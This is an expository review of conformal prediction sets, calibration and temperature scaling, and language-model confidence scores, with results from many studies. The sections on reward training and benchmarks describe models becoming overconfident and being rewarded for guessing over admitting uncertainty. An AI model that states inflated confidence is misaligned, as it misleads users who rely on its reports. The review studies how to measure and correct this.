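Cohen and colleagues compared naive and conformal prediction sets for frequentist and Bayesian learning. In their main experiment, a receiver had to identify which of eight symbols a transmitter had sent after noise and faulty hardware distorted the signal. A small neural network learned from a few symbols that the receiver already knew. The researchers ran 50 trials, each with a new channel and 100 test symbols, and aimed for 90 percent coverage.

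With little training data, the naive sets fell short of 90 percent coverage under both kinds of learning. The trials averaged over many channels, but the guarantee for exact Bayesian averaging also requires a prior that matches those channels, and Cohen and colleagues used a standard normal prior on the network's weights. They also approximated the posterior with a sampler that used a twentieth of the usual noise variance, which may have made the posterior colder than the prior and likelihood imply.

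All the conformal methods reached the target coverage, but with larger sets than the naive method. Split conformal prediction produced the largest sets because its network trained on only half of the data. Cross-validation wastes less data by dividing it into several parts and training one network for each part on all the others, so every example is used for both training and checking. A candidate label enters the set if enough held-out examples have scores at least as high as the label's score from the same network. Cross-validation has a weaker guarantee, only 80 percent coverage for a 90 percent target, but it still reached 90 percent in these experiments.

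Bayesian scores generally gave smaller conformal sets than frequentist ones. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the better calibration of Bayesian learning, but this explanation is doubtful. They used the log loss as the score, and a conformal set depends only on how the scores rank, because the threshold is one of those scores. Correcting the probabilities without changing their order would leave every set unchanged. The Bayesian networks must therefore have ranked the candidate labels better across inputs.

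In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a convolutional network to recognise which of 24 modulation schemes (ways of encoding data in a radio wave) had produced a signal. They trained it by gradient descent, so this experiment concerns frequentist learning. They used 4,800 examples and repeated the experiment 32 times. The naive sets' coverage again averaged below 90 percent and varied widely between runs. The conformal sets' coverage met the target on average and varied less. Cross-validation with six parts was enough to give smaller sets than split conformal prediction, but it required training six networks.

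### Large image classifiers

With more data and a recalibrated classifier, the naive set can come close to its target coverage but be far too large. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, tested nine networks on ImageNet. They first applied temperature scaling, then compared methods over 100 random splits of the data, each with 20,000 images for setting thresholds and 20,000 for testing.

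One of the conformal methods, adaptive prediction sets (APS), keeps the naive idea of adding up probabilities but chooses the total from held-out data. If sets that total 93 percent turn out to cover 90 percent of held-out cases, it uses 93. Their own method, regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), adds a penalty for labels far down the list. Leaving aside a random term that handles the last label, its score is

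$$s(x,y) = \underbrace{\textstyle\sum_{j \le r} p_{(j)}}_{\text{APS}} + \lambda \max(0,\, r - r_0),$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest probability, $r$ is the rank of label $y$, and the penalty $\lambda$ applies to each place below rank $r_0$. APS and RAPS had a coverage of 90 percent for every network, to within 0.1 points. These are the results for four of the networks:

| Network | Accuracy | Naive coverage | Naive size | APS size | RAPS size |
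|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 88.9% | 17.1 | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 89.5% | 9.8 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 89.5% | 15.5 | 16.2 | 4.4 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 88.5% | 75.4 | 89.1 | 5.3 |

Naive coverage was at most 1.5 points below the target, but the sets were very large. On a hard image, a network spreads some of its probability over hundreds of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in an almost random order, so reaching a total probability of 90 percent can take dozens of labels. For ResNet-152, listing the top two or three labels for every image reached 90 percent coverage with an average of 2.6 labels, while the naive sets were larger and had lower coverage.

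More recent networks give smaller sets, mainly because they are more accurate. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, tested 17 large pretrained models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With all three conformal methods they tried, the more accurate models tended to give smaller sets. A plain threshold on each label's probability gave the smallest sets, RAPS gave slightly larger ones, and APS gave much larger ones. But as the datasets became more complex, the plain threshold covered classes less evenly for the more accurate models, whereas accuracy had little effect on how evenly APS covered them.

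### Limits of the guarantee

Overall coverage of 90 percent can hide much lower coverage for some inputs. Suppose 90 percent of a clinic's patients belong to a common group, for whom the prediction sets include the true disease 95 percent of the time. The rest belong to a rare group, for whom the sets include it only 45 percent of the time. Overall coverage meets the 90 percent target, but the sets omit the true disease for more than half of the patients in the rare group.

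Angelopoulos and colleagues looked for this problem by grouping ImageNet images by the size of their sets. These are the coverages for ResNet-152:

| Labels in the set | APS | RAPS, light penalty | RAPS, heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 88% | 88% | 93% |
| 2–3 | 91% | 91% | 94% |
| 4–6 | 91% | 91% | 83% |
| 7–10 | 93% | 93% | no such sets |
| 11–100 | 94% | 93% | no such sets |
| 101–1,000 | 97% | 90% | no such sets |

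APS covered hard images too often and easy ones not quite often enough. The heavy penalty limited every set to five labels, and coverage was then only 83 percent on about 6,000 of the 20,000 images, presumably the hard ones. A light penalty gave the most even coverage. The smallest average set size is therefore not always the best choice.

When inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees 90 percent coverage for each exact input under every possible distribution would need uselessly large sets. Zeni and colleagues review the proofs. A user can get a guarantee for each of a few groups by setting a separate threshold for each. The clinic could do this for its two kinds of patient if it had enough held-out cases of the rare kind.

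The guarantee also fails when new cases come from a different population. If the rare patients rise from 10 to 50 percent of the total, average coverage falls from 90 to 70 percent, even though the relation between symptoms and disease has not changed. Resetting the threshold with data from the new population restores the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this for ImageNet-V2, the newly collected set of similar photographs. RAPS again reached 90 percent coverage with ResNet-152, but its average set grew from 2.1 to 5.7 labels.

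When conditions keep changing, a system can adjust its sets after every outcome. Cohen and colleagues tested this on predicting the strength of a radio signal, where the prediction is an interval instead of a set of labels. A number $\theta$ controls how far the method widens each interval, and after each outcome it changes to

$$\theta + \gamma\,(\text{miss} - \alpha),$$

where "miss" is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step. After $I$ predictions, $\theta$ has changed by $\gamma$ times the number of misses minus $\alpha I$. Very wide intervals stop missing and very narrow ones miss often, so $\theta$ stays within a limited range. The share of misses must therefore approach $\alpha$, with no assumption about exchangeability. On two series of measurements, coverage converged to 90 percent with intervals about 8 percent wider than the naive ones,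 which fell short. This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so many misses can still come together just after a change.

### Does better calibration give smaller sets?

Many researchers apply temperature scaling before conformal prediction, on the assumption that better probabilities give better sets. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, tested this with six combinations of network and dataset. All the networks were overconfident, so the fitted temperatures were above 1. The table shows the average set size before and after scaling for four of the combinations, with a 90 percent target:

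| Data and network | Temperature | Plain threshold | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 2.98 → 4.27 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 |

Temperature scaling hardly affected the sets built with the plain threshold but made APS and RAPS sets larger, by more than 70 percent for APS in two cases. Some of the large APS set sizes in Angelopoulos and colleagues' benchmark probably come from the temperature scaling they applied first.

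The plain threshold is insensitive to temperature scaling because its sets depend only on how the probabilities rank. With two classes, scaling preserves this ranking, so the sets can't change. With more classes, it can reorder labels from different inputs, but this had little effect on average set size.

APS differs because it adds up probabilities. Suppose the cutoff comes from a hard held-out case with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, where the second label is the true one, so the cutoff is 0.80. A new, easier input has probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, so its first label alone reaches the cutoff. A temperature of 2 lowers the cutoff to 0.66, but it lowers the easy input's top probability further, to 0.58, so the set now includes a second label. Dabah and Tirer prove that higher temperatures always lower the cutoff and argue, under simplifying assumptions, that they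 usually lower the totals of typical inputs by more. In their experiment with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, about a third of the sets grew, about half stayed the same size and a small minority shrank.

The larger sets came with more even coverage across classes. Dabah and Tirer measured how far coverage was from 90 percent in the 5 percent of classes where it was furthest off. For APS with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, scaling reduced this gap from 12.6 to 9.0 percentage points. If a classifier's probabilities were exactly right, APS would give every input the same coverage, and the plain threshold would give the smallest average sets. APS is designed for equal coverage rather than small sets, so better calibration seems to bring it closer to its purpose.

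In *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with six calibration methods, also using a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. The methods lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 8.8 percent to between 3.0 and 4.4 percent, but raised the average APS set size from 4.9 labels to between 6.7 and 12.5. One of the six, a Bayesian method, halved ECE and raised the average size to 7.6. Cohen and colleagues got smaller sets with Bayesian networks, but they used a score that depends only on ranking, so the two results may not conflict. With the plain threshold, Xi and colleagues found no clear relation between calibration and set size.

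Xi and colleagues conclude that high confidence makes adaptive sets smaller. On ImageNet, lowering the temperature of one network from 1.3 to 0.5 cut its average APS set from 20 labels to 5. They also say they prove that lower temperatures give smaller sets on average, but they prove only that an upper limit on the average size falls, so the experiments are better evidence. At extremely low temperatures the sets grew again because small probabilities were rounded to zero.

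The effect should reverse for an underconfident network, because recalibration sharpens its probabilities. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) supports this, reporting that temperature scaling's effect on set size depended on whether it sharpened or softened the probabilities. Recalibrating a network such as ConvNeXt might therefore make its APS sets smaller.

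Users can have both calibrated scores and small sets. Dabah and Tirer suggest fitting one temperature for the confidence score shown to the user and choosing another for building the sets, based on how much uneven coverage the user will accept in exchange for smaller sets. Neither choice affects average coverage, as long as the user sets the conformal threshold on separate data.

### Conformal prediction and Bayesian probability

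Researchers disagree about whether conformal prediction can replace Bayesian uncertainty. Zeni and colleagues favour conformal prediction for real data, because the prior is usually arbitrary and a wrong one can make Bayesian intervals misleading. They cite experiments on artificial data in which Bayesian intervals were valid and slightly narrower than conformal ones when the prior was right. As the prior gets worse, Bayesian intervals lose coverage without changing width, while conformal intervals widen and keep their coverage. In Melev and Kauermann's regression experiments, Bayesian intervals also had the same width under every prior.

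Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, accept the coverage guarantee but deny that it provides what a Bayesian prediction does. A Bayesian prediction is a probability distribution for the case at hand, which its user can update on new information or combine with how serious each mistake would be. The coverage guarantee only means that conformal sets produced by the same rule will, on average, contain the true class at least as often as the chosen rate.

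A method's coverage is easy to confuse with the probability that a particular set contains the true label. Bellotti and Zhao write that if a conformal set for one patient contains diseases B and D at the 95 percent level, the patient has one of them with 95 percent probability. The coverage guarantee doesn't support this. In Dabah and Tirer's results for CIFAR-10, the plain threshold gave sets with an average of 0.91 labels, so at least 9 percent were empty. An empty set never contains the true label, even though the method has 90 percent coverage.

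Datta and colleagues also show that the ranks behind conformal prediction can't serve as a consistent set of beliefs. Take two exchangeable numbers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ that are never equal. By symmetry, $Y_2$ is larger half of the time, so someone might decide to believe, whatever $Y_1$ turns out to be, that $Y_2$ has a 50 percent chance of exceeding it. No ordinary probability distribution allows this. Let $f$ be any bounded, strictly increasing function. The belief implies that

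$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(Y_1);\, Y_2 > Y_1\bigr] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[f(Y_1)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(Y_1);\, Y_1 > Y_2\bigr],$$

where each outer expectation counts only the cases that satisfy the condition after the semicolon. By exchangeability, the right side equals $\mathbb{E}[f(Y_2);\, Y_2 > Y_1]$. So $f(Y_1)$ and $f(Y_2)$ have the same average over the cases where $Y_2$ is larger. This is impossible, because $f(Y_2)$ is larger in every one of them. The 50 percent figure is right on average over both numbers, but it can't be right after every possible first number.

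They also object that conformal sets depend on the mix of inputs, as in the clinic whose coverage fell when the rare patients became more common. A Bayesian prediction has this problem only if the model is wrong about how the label depends on the input. In the blood marker example, the logistic regression would end up with different risk estimates if the clinic saw more patients with a low marker.

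The choice between them should depend on the use. A set is enough for a doctor who wants a shortlist of diseases to test for. It isn't enough for deciding on a risky treatment, because the set would be the same whether B and D had probabilities of 94 and 4 percent or 50 and 48 percent. Datta and colleagues recommend keeping a probability model for such decisions and using conformal prediction as a final check. Zeni and colleagues also recommend combining the two, by computing the conformal scores from a model that the user believes in. The sets are then small if the model is right, and still have the promised average coverage if it is wrong, provided the cases are exchangeable.

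## Confidence scores of language models

A doctor could also ask a language model to choose between disease B and disease D. A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text. If the doctor labels four diseases A to D and asks for a letter, the model acts as a classifier with four classes. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the model's answer and confidence score in the same way as for any other classifier. The model makes a plug-in prediction because it uses one fitted set of parameters.

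A language model usually assigns some probability to tokens that aren't among the answer options. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) therefore divides each option's probability by the total for all the options. If B gets 54 percent, D gets 36 percent and other tokens get the remaining 10 percent, the confidence in B is 60 percent.

### Three scores for the same answer

Because a language model writes text, its users can get a confidence score in two other ways:

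| Score | How to get it | What it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability of the answer's token from the softmax | How often this token follows such a text |
| Agreement | Ask the same question many times and find the share of the most common answer | How consistently the model gives this answer |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write a percentage beside its answer | Whatever training has linked to such percentages |

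When a model answers with a single letter and no text before it, token probability and agreement are the same apart from sampling noise. They differ when the model writes out its reasoning first. Suppose the reasoning leads to B in 60 of 100 attempts and to D in the other 40. Agreement is 60 percent, but each attempt has settled on a disease before the final letter, so that letter's token probability is close to 100 percent every time. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) reports token probabilities this high in a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to reason for the study. The model was right 63 percent of the time, and its answer tokens had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36.

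Comparing a model's answers to the same question can reveal uncertainty that a single answer does not show. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times in May 2025 and got three different wrong dates. But agreement between answers does not guarantee that they are correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

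Stated confidence is the least closely related to the other two. The model generates the percentage as text, just as it generates the answer, and no formula relates that percentage to the probability of the answer. A model can write "80 percent" after an answer whose token had a probability of 99 percent.

### Why pretraining tends to calibrate token probabilities

Developers first train a language model to minimise the log loss of each next token in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. If a base model gives its top option 70 percent on a group of questions where that option is right 60 percent of the time, lowering the 70 to 60 would reduce its log loss on these questions from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model has confidence calibration exactly when no adjustment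 of this kind can lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy for the network to learn. This is plausible, but they have only partial proofs of it.

Kalai and colleagues give a simpler version of the argument. They multiply the probabilities of all texts whose probability exceeds some threshold by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. The slope of the loss with respect to that factor equals a measure of miscalibration, so this measure is zero at a minimum of the loss. They point out that this result covers only one threshold and is weaker than a low ECE.

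Image networks also minimise the log loss, yet many become overconfident because they fit all their training labels. Language models usually train on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so they have much less opportunity to memorise it. Their training loss therefore stays closer to their loss on new text, which probably explains much of the difference in overconfidence.

A calibrated base model can still write falsehoods. If the training text contains nothing about someone's birthday, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365. When it generates text, it still writes a single date, which is almost certainly wrong, and the reader doesn't see the low probability. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20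 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

### How training by reward can undo it

Developers then turn the base model into an assistant, often with reinforcement learning as the last step. The model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. For questions with known answers, the score, or reward, is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

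Take a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, where the first option is right with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Let $q$ be the probability of choosing the first. The log loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, but the expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Always choosing the first option raises the share of right answers from 52 to 60 percent, so the training does what its developers want. It also leaves the model certain of answers that are wrong 40 percent of the time.

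Many developers add a penalty for departing from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best policy then multiplies each option's original probability by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales. With $\beta = 0.1$,

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}\; e^{(0.6-0.4)/0.1} = 1.5\,e^2 \approx 11.1,$$

so $q$ is about 0.92. The penalty prevents complete certainty, but the model is still overconfident by 32 percentage points.

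Temperature scaling can correct most of this overconfidence. When the original probabilities were 80 and 20 percent, the same training raises the 80 to more than 99.9. Dividing the logits by 5.5 brings that score back to about 79 percent and the earlier inflated score back to about 61 percent. This works because the training keeps the options in the same order and raises the more probable ones the most.

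Practical training methods add further distortions. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) examines GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that gives every token in an answer the same credit. Tokens that had nothing to do with success therefore become more probable too, and the model's token probabilities approach certainty even in wrong answers. Xie and colleagues extend the argument to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. DPO rewards a wide gap between the two answers' probabilities, regardless of how often each is right.

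### Early measurements

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. On a wide range of multiple-choice questions, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated if the prompt labeled the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. It got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

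They also showed the model its own answer to an open question, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of the token for "True" as a confidence score. Without examples, this score was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 percent. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated. They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether their own answers would be correct. After training on trivia, the predictions were well calibrated for new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated for arithmetic, code and story completion, where they were mostly too low.

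A version of the model trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated. The same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed this on three tests, much as in the two-option example.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares the model's calibration before and after post-training on questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. The base model's probabilities generally matched its accuracy, but post-training made calibration significantly worse. GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers with an average probability of 96 percent were right 93 percent of the time for GPT-4 and 55 percent of the time for GPT-3.5 (*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, 2023).

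Reward may not be the only cause. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that most of the loss of calibration came from instruction tuning, which trains a base model on example requests and replies, and that reinforcement learning afterwards did little further harm. Instruction tuning normally uses the same log loss as pretraining, but on far less text and often for several passes, so overfitting may partly explain the result.

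*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that asking the assistants ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude for their confidence as a percentage usually gave better calibrated scores than their token probabilities, often with half the ECE.

### Calibration over meanings

A language model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of one answer is split between many strings. Smaller classifiers don't have this problem, and lettered options avoid it. Nakkiran and colleagues instead sample 50 responses to each question, sort them into classes by meaning, and use the share of the largest class as the confidence score. The language model can then be treated as an ordinary classifier with a very large number of classes.

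The study included more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families, with roughly 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, hard factual questions, and school and competition mathematics. Almost all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Model size made no clear difference to calibration, unlike in Kadavath and colleagues' tests with lettered options.

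The assistants made from these models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with only instruction tuning were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* had attributed miscalibration to instruction tuning, so the effect of this tuning probably depends on its data. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that calibration also worsened after pretraining in Llama-3.1-8B, which was well calibrated on MMLU as a base model but clearly overconfident in later versions.

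Written reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics, but it made base models underconfident. Suppose each attempt at a problem is right 60 percent of the time and the wrong answers are scattered. The most common of 50 answers is then almost always right, although only about 60 percent of the answers match it. An ensemble of calibrated networks is underconfident for a similar reason.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to what the network can predict before it starts writing. To lower its confidence in "Paris", the network has to change the probability of the first token, so it must already encode how likely it is to end up with that answer. It usually doesn't encode this before a long calculation. They tested this explanation on Qwen2.5 models by training a small add-on to predict each model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on succeeded,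 the model tended to be well calibrated.

Free-text answers also need a judge. Outside mathematics, Nakkiran and colleagues mostly used another language model to extract and group the answers, and a judge's mistakes affect the measured calibration. If a judge wrongly rejects a tenth of the right answers, answers with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 80 percent appear to be right only 72 percent of the time.

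### Rewarding accurate confidence

If a reward for correctness ignores confidence, the obvious remedy is a reward that includes it. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

$$\text{reward} = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2,$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0. For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the best report is $q = p$, and the expected reward is then $p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The log loss would not work here. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right would earn an expected $0.60 - 0.67 = -0.07$, less than the zero for an answer that is certainly wrong and has a stated confidence of 0 percent.

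They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
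| The same, with a second model to predict correctness | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In the second row, the ECE equals the error rate on both sets of questions, which is what a model would get by stating 100 percent every time. The reward for correctness lowered ECE on HotpotQA only because it raised accuracy. The base model's stated confidence was also very poorly calibrated, so any calibration that token probabilities gain from pretraining doesn't automatically carry over to the percentages a model writes in its text.

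Training with the Brier score in the reward gave excellent calibration on HotpotQA, but the ECE elsewhere was still large, at 0.21. In a separate run on mathematics, the ECE was 0.10 with this method and 0.26 with the correctness reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) likewise found that Qwen 2.5 (3B) was most overconfident after training on correctness alone and well calibrated after training with either of two rewards that use the Brier score.

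Another remedy is to return to the log loss. In March 2026 Xie and colleagues reported that Qwen3-4B's average ECE on seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034 after further training on examples with known answers. Those examples came from the same seven tasks, so the result is little evidence about other questions.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions tracked accuracy. In other domains, they instead tracked how consistently the model answered, so they would miss errors that the model makes every time.

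The way developers grade models can also work against calibration. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with any chance of being right beats an admission of ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer that is right with probability $p$ is then

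$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a guess with a 60 percent chance of being right loses three on average. (For a threshold of 75 percent the penalty should be 3, not 2 as the paper prints.)

### Measurements of 2026 models

Developers publish little about their models' calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Outside researchers often can't see the token probabilities of commercial models, so most of their measurements use stated confidence.

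ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, published in July, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. A quarter of the questions were meant to be unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25 percent has a Brier score of 0.1875.

| Respondent | Brier score |
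|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer with internet access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their true chance of being right. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so the ranking does not measure calibration alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7 percent of the time, and reporting that figure for every answer would have given it a score of 0.143. The volunteer was right 70.5 percent of the time and would have scored 0.208 with the same strategy. The volunteer's percentages therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than Gemini's did.

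Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in this test. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, the same model in its thinking mode had a calibration error of 46 percent. A copy of Wikipedia's article on the exam gives these results, which it credits to Scale AI and dates to 18 February 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
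| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |

According to Scale AI's page on *Humanity's Last Exam*, calibration error is the root mean square gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and another language model, o3-mini, judges the answers. Early models had calibration errors above 80 percent and accuracy below 10 percent, so newer models are an improvement.

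These errors probably exaggerate overconfidence on ordinary questions. The organisers accepted a question only if several leading models of the time had failed on it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. This filter removed questions on which high confidence was justified, and later models are likely to share some of the earlier ones' mistakes. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30 percent of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partially replicated the finding.

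A low calibration error isn't the only thing a user might want from a score. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave a probability of success for each, and then worked on them until 1 September. After the researchers excluded unsuitable problems, 87 remained:

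| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model solved nine of the open problems, but its forecasts implied that it would solve about 54. The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, whereas a forecast of 10 percent for every problem would have given a Brier score of 0.093. The ranking was still informative, since a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71 percent of the time, counting ties as half. That figure is rough because the model solved only nine problems.

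Part of the overconfidence arises because a model that picks the problems with its highest forecasts tends to pick problems whose forecasts are too high. Its forecasts for a random set of conjectures might be less inflated. The outcome also depends on how long the model keeps trying, whereas an image classifier's answer is right or wrong as soon as it is given.

Even formal proofs required judgement about what counted as success. The proof-checking program Lean accepted two further solutions that worked only because the researchers' wording left out some conditions. These solutions didn't settle the conjectures as intended, so Khaitan and colleagues excluded both problems.

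Stated confidence is not always useful even for ranking a model's answers by how likely they are to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), an October case study, tested this in six leading models on one narrow task, guessing an author's age. For five of the six, confidence was unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between models, so on this task a stated percentage was a better indication of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was right.
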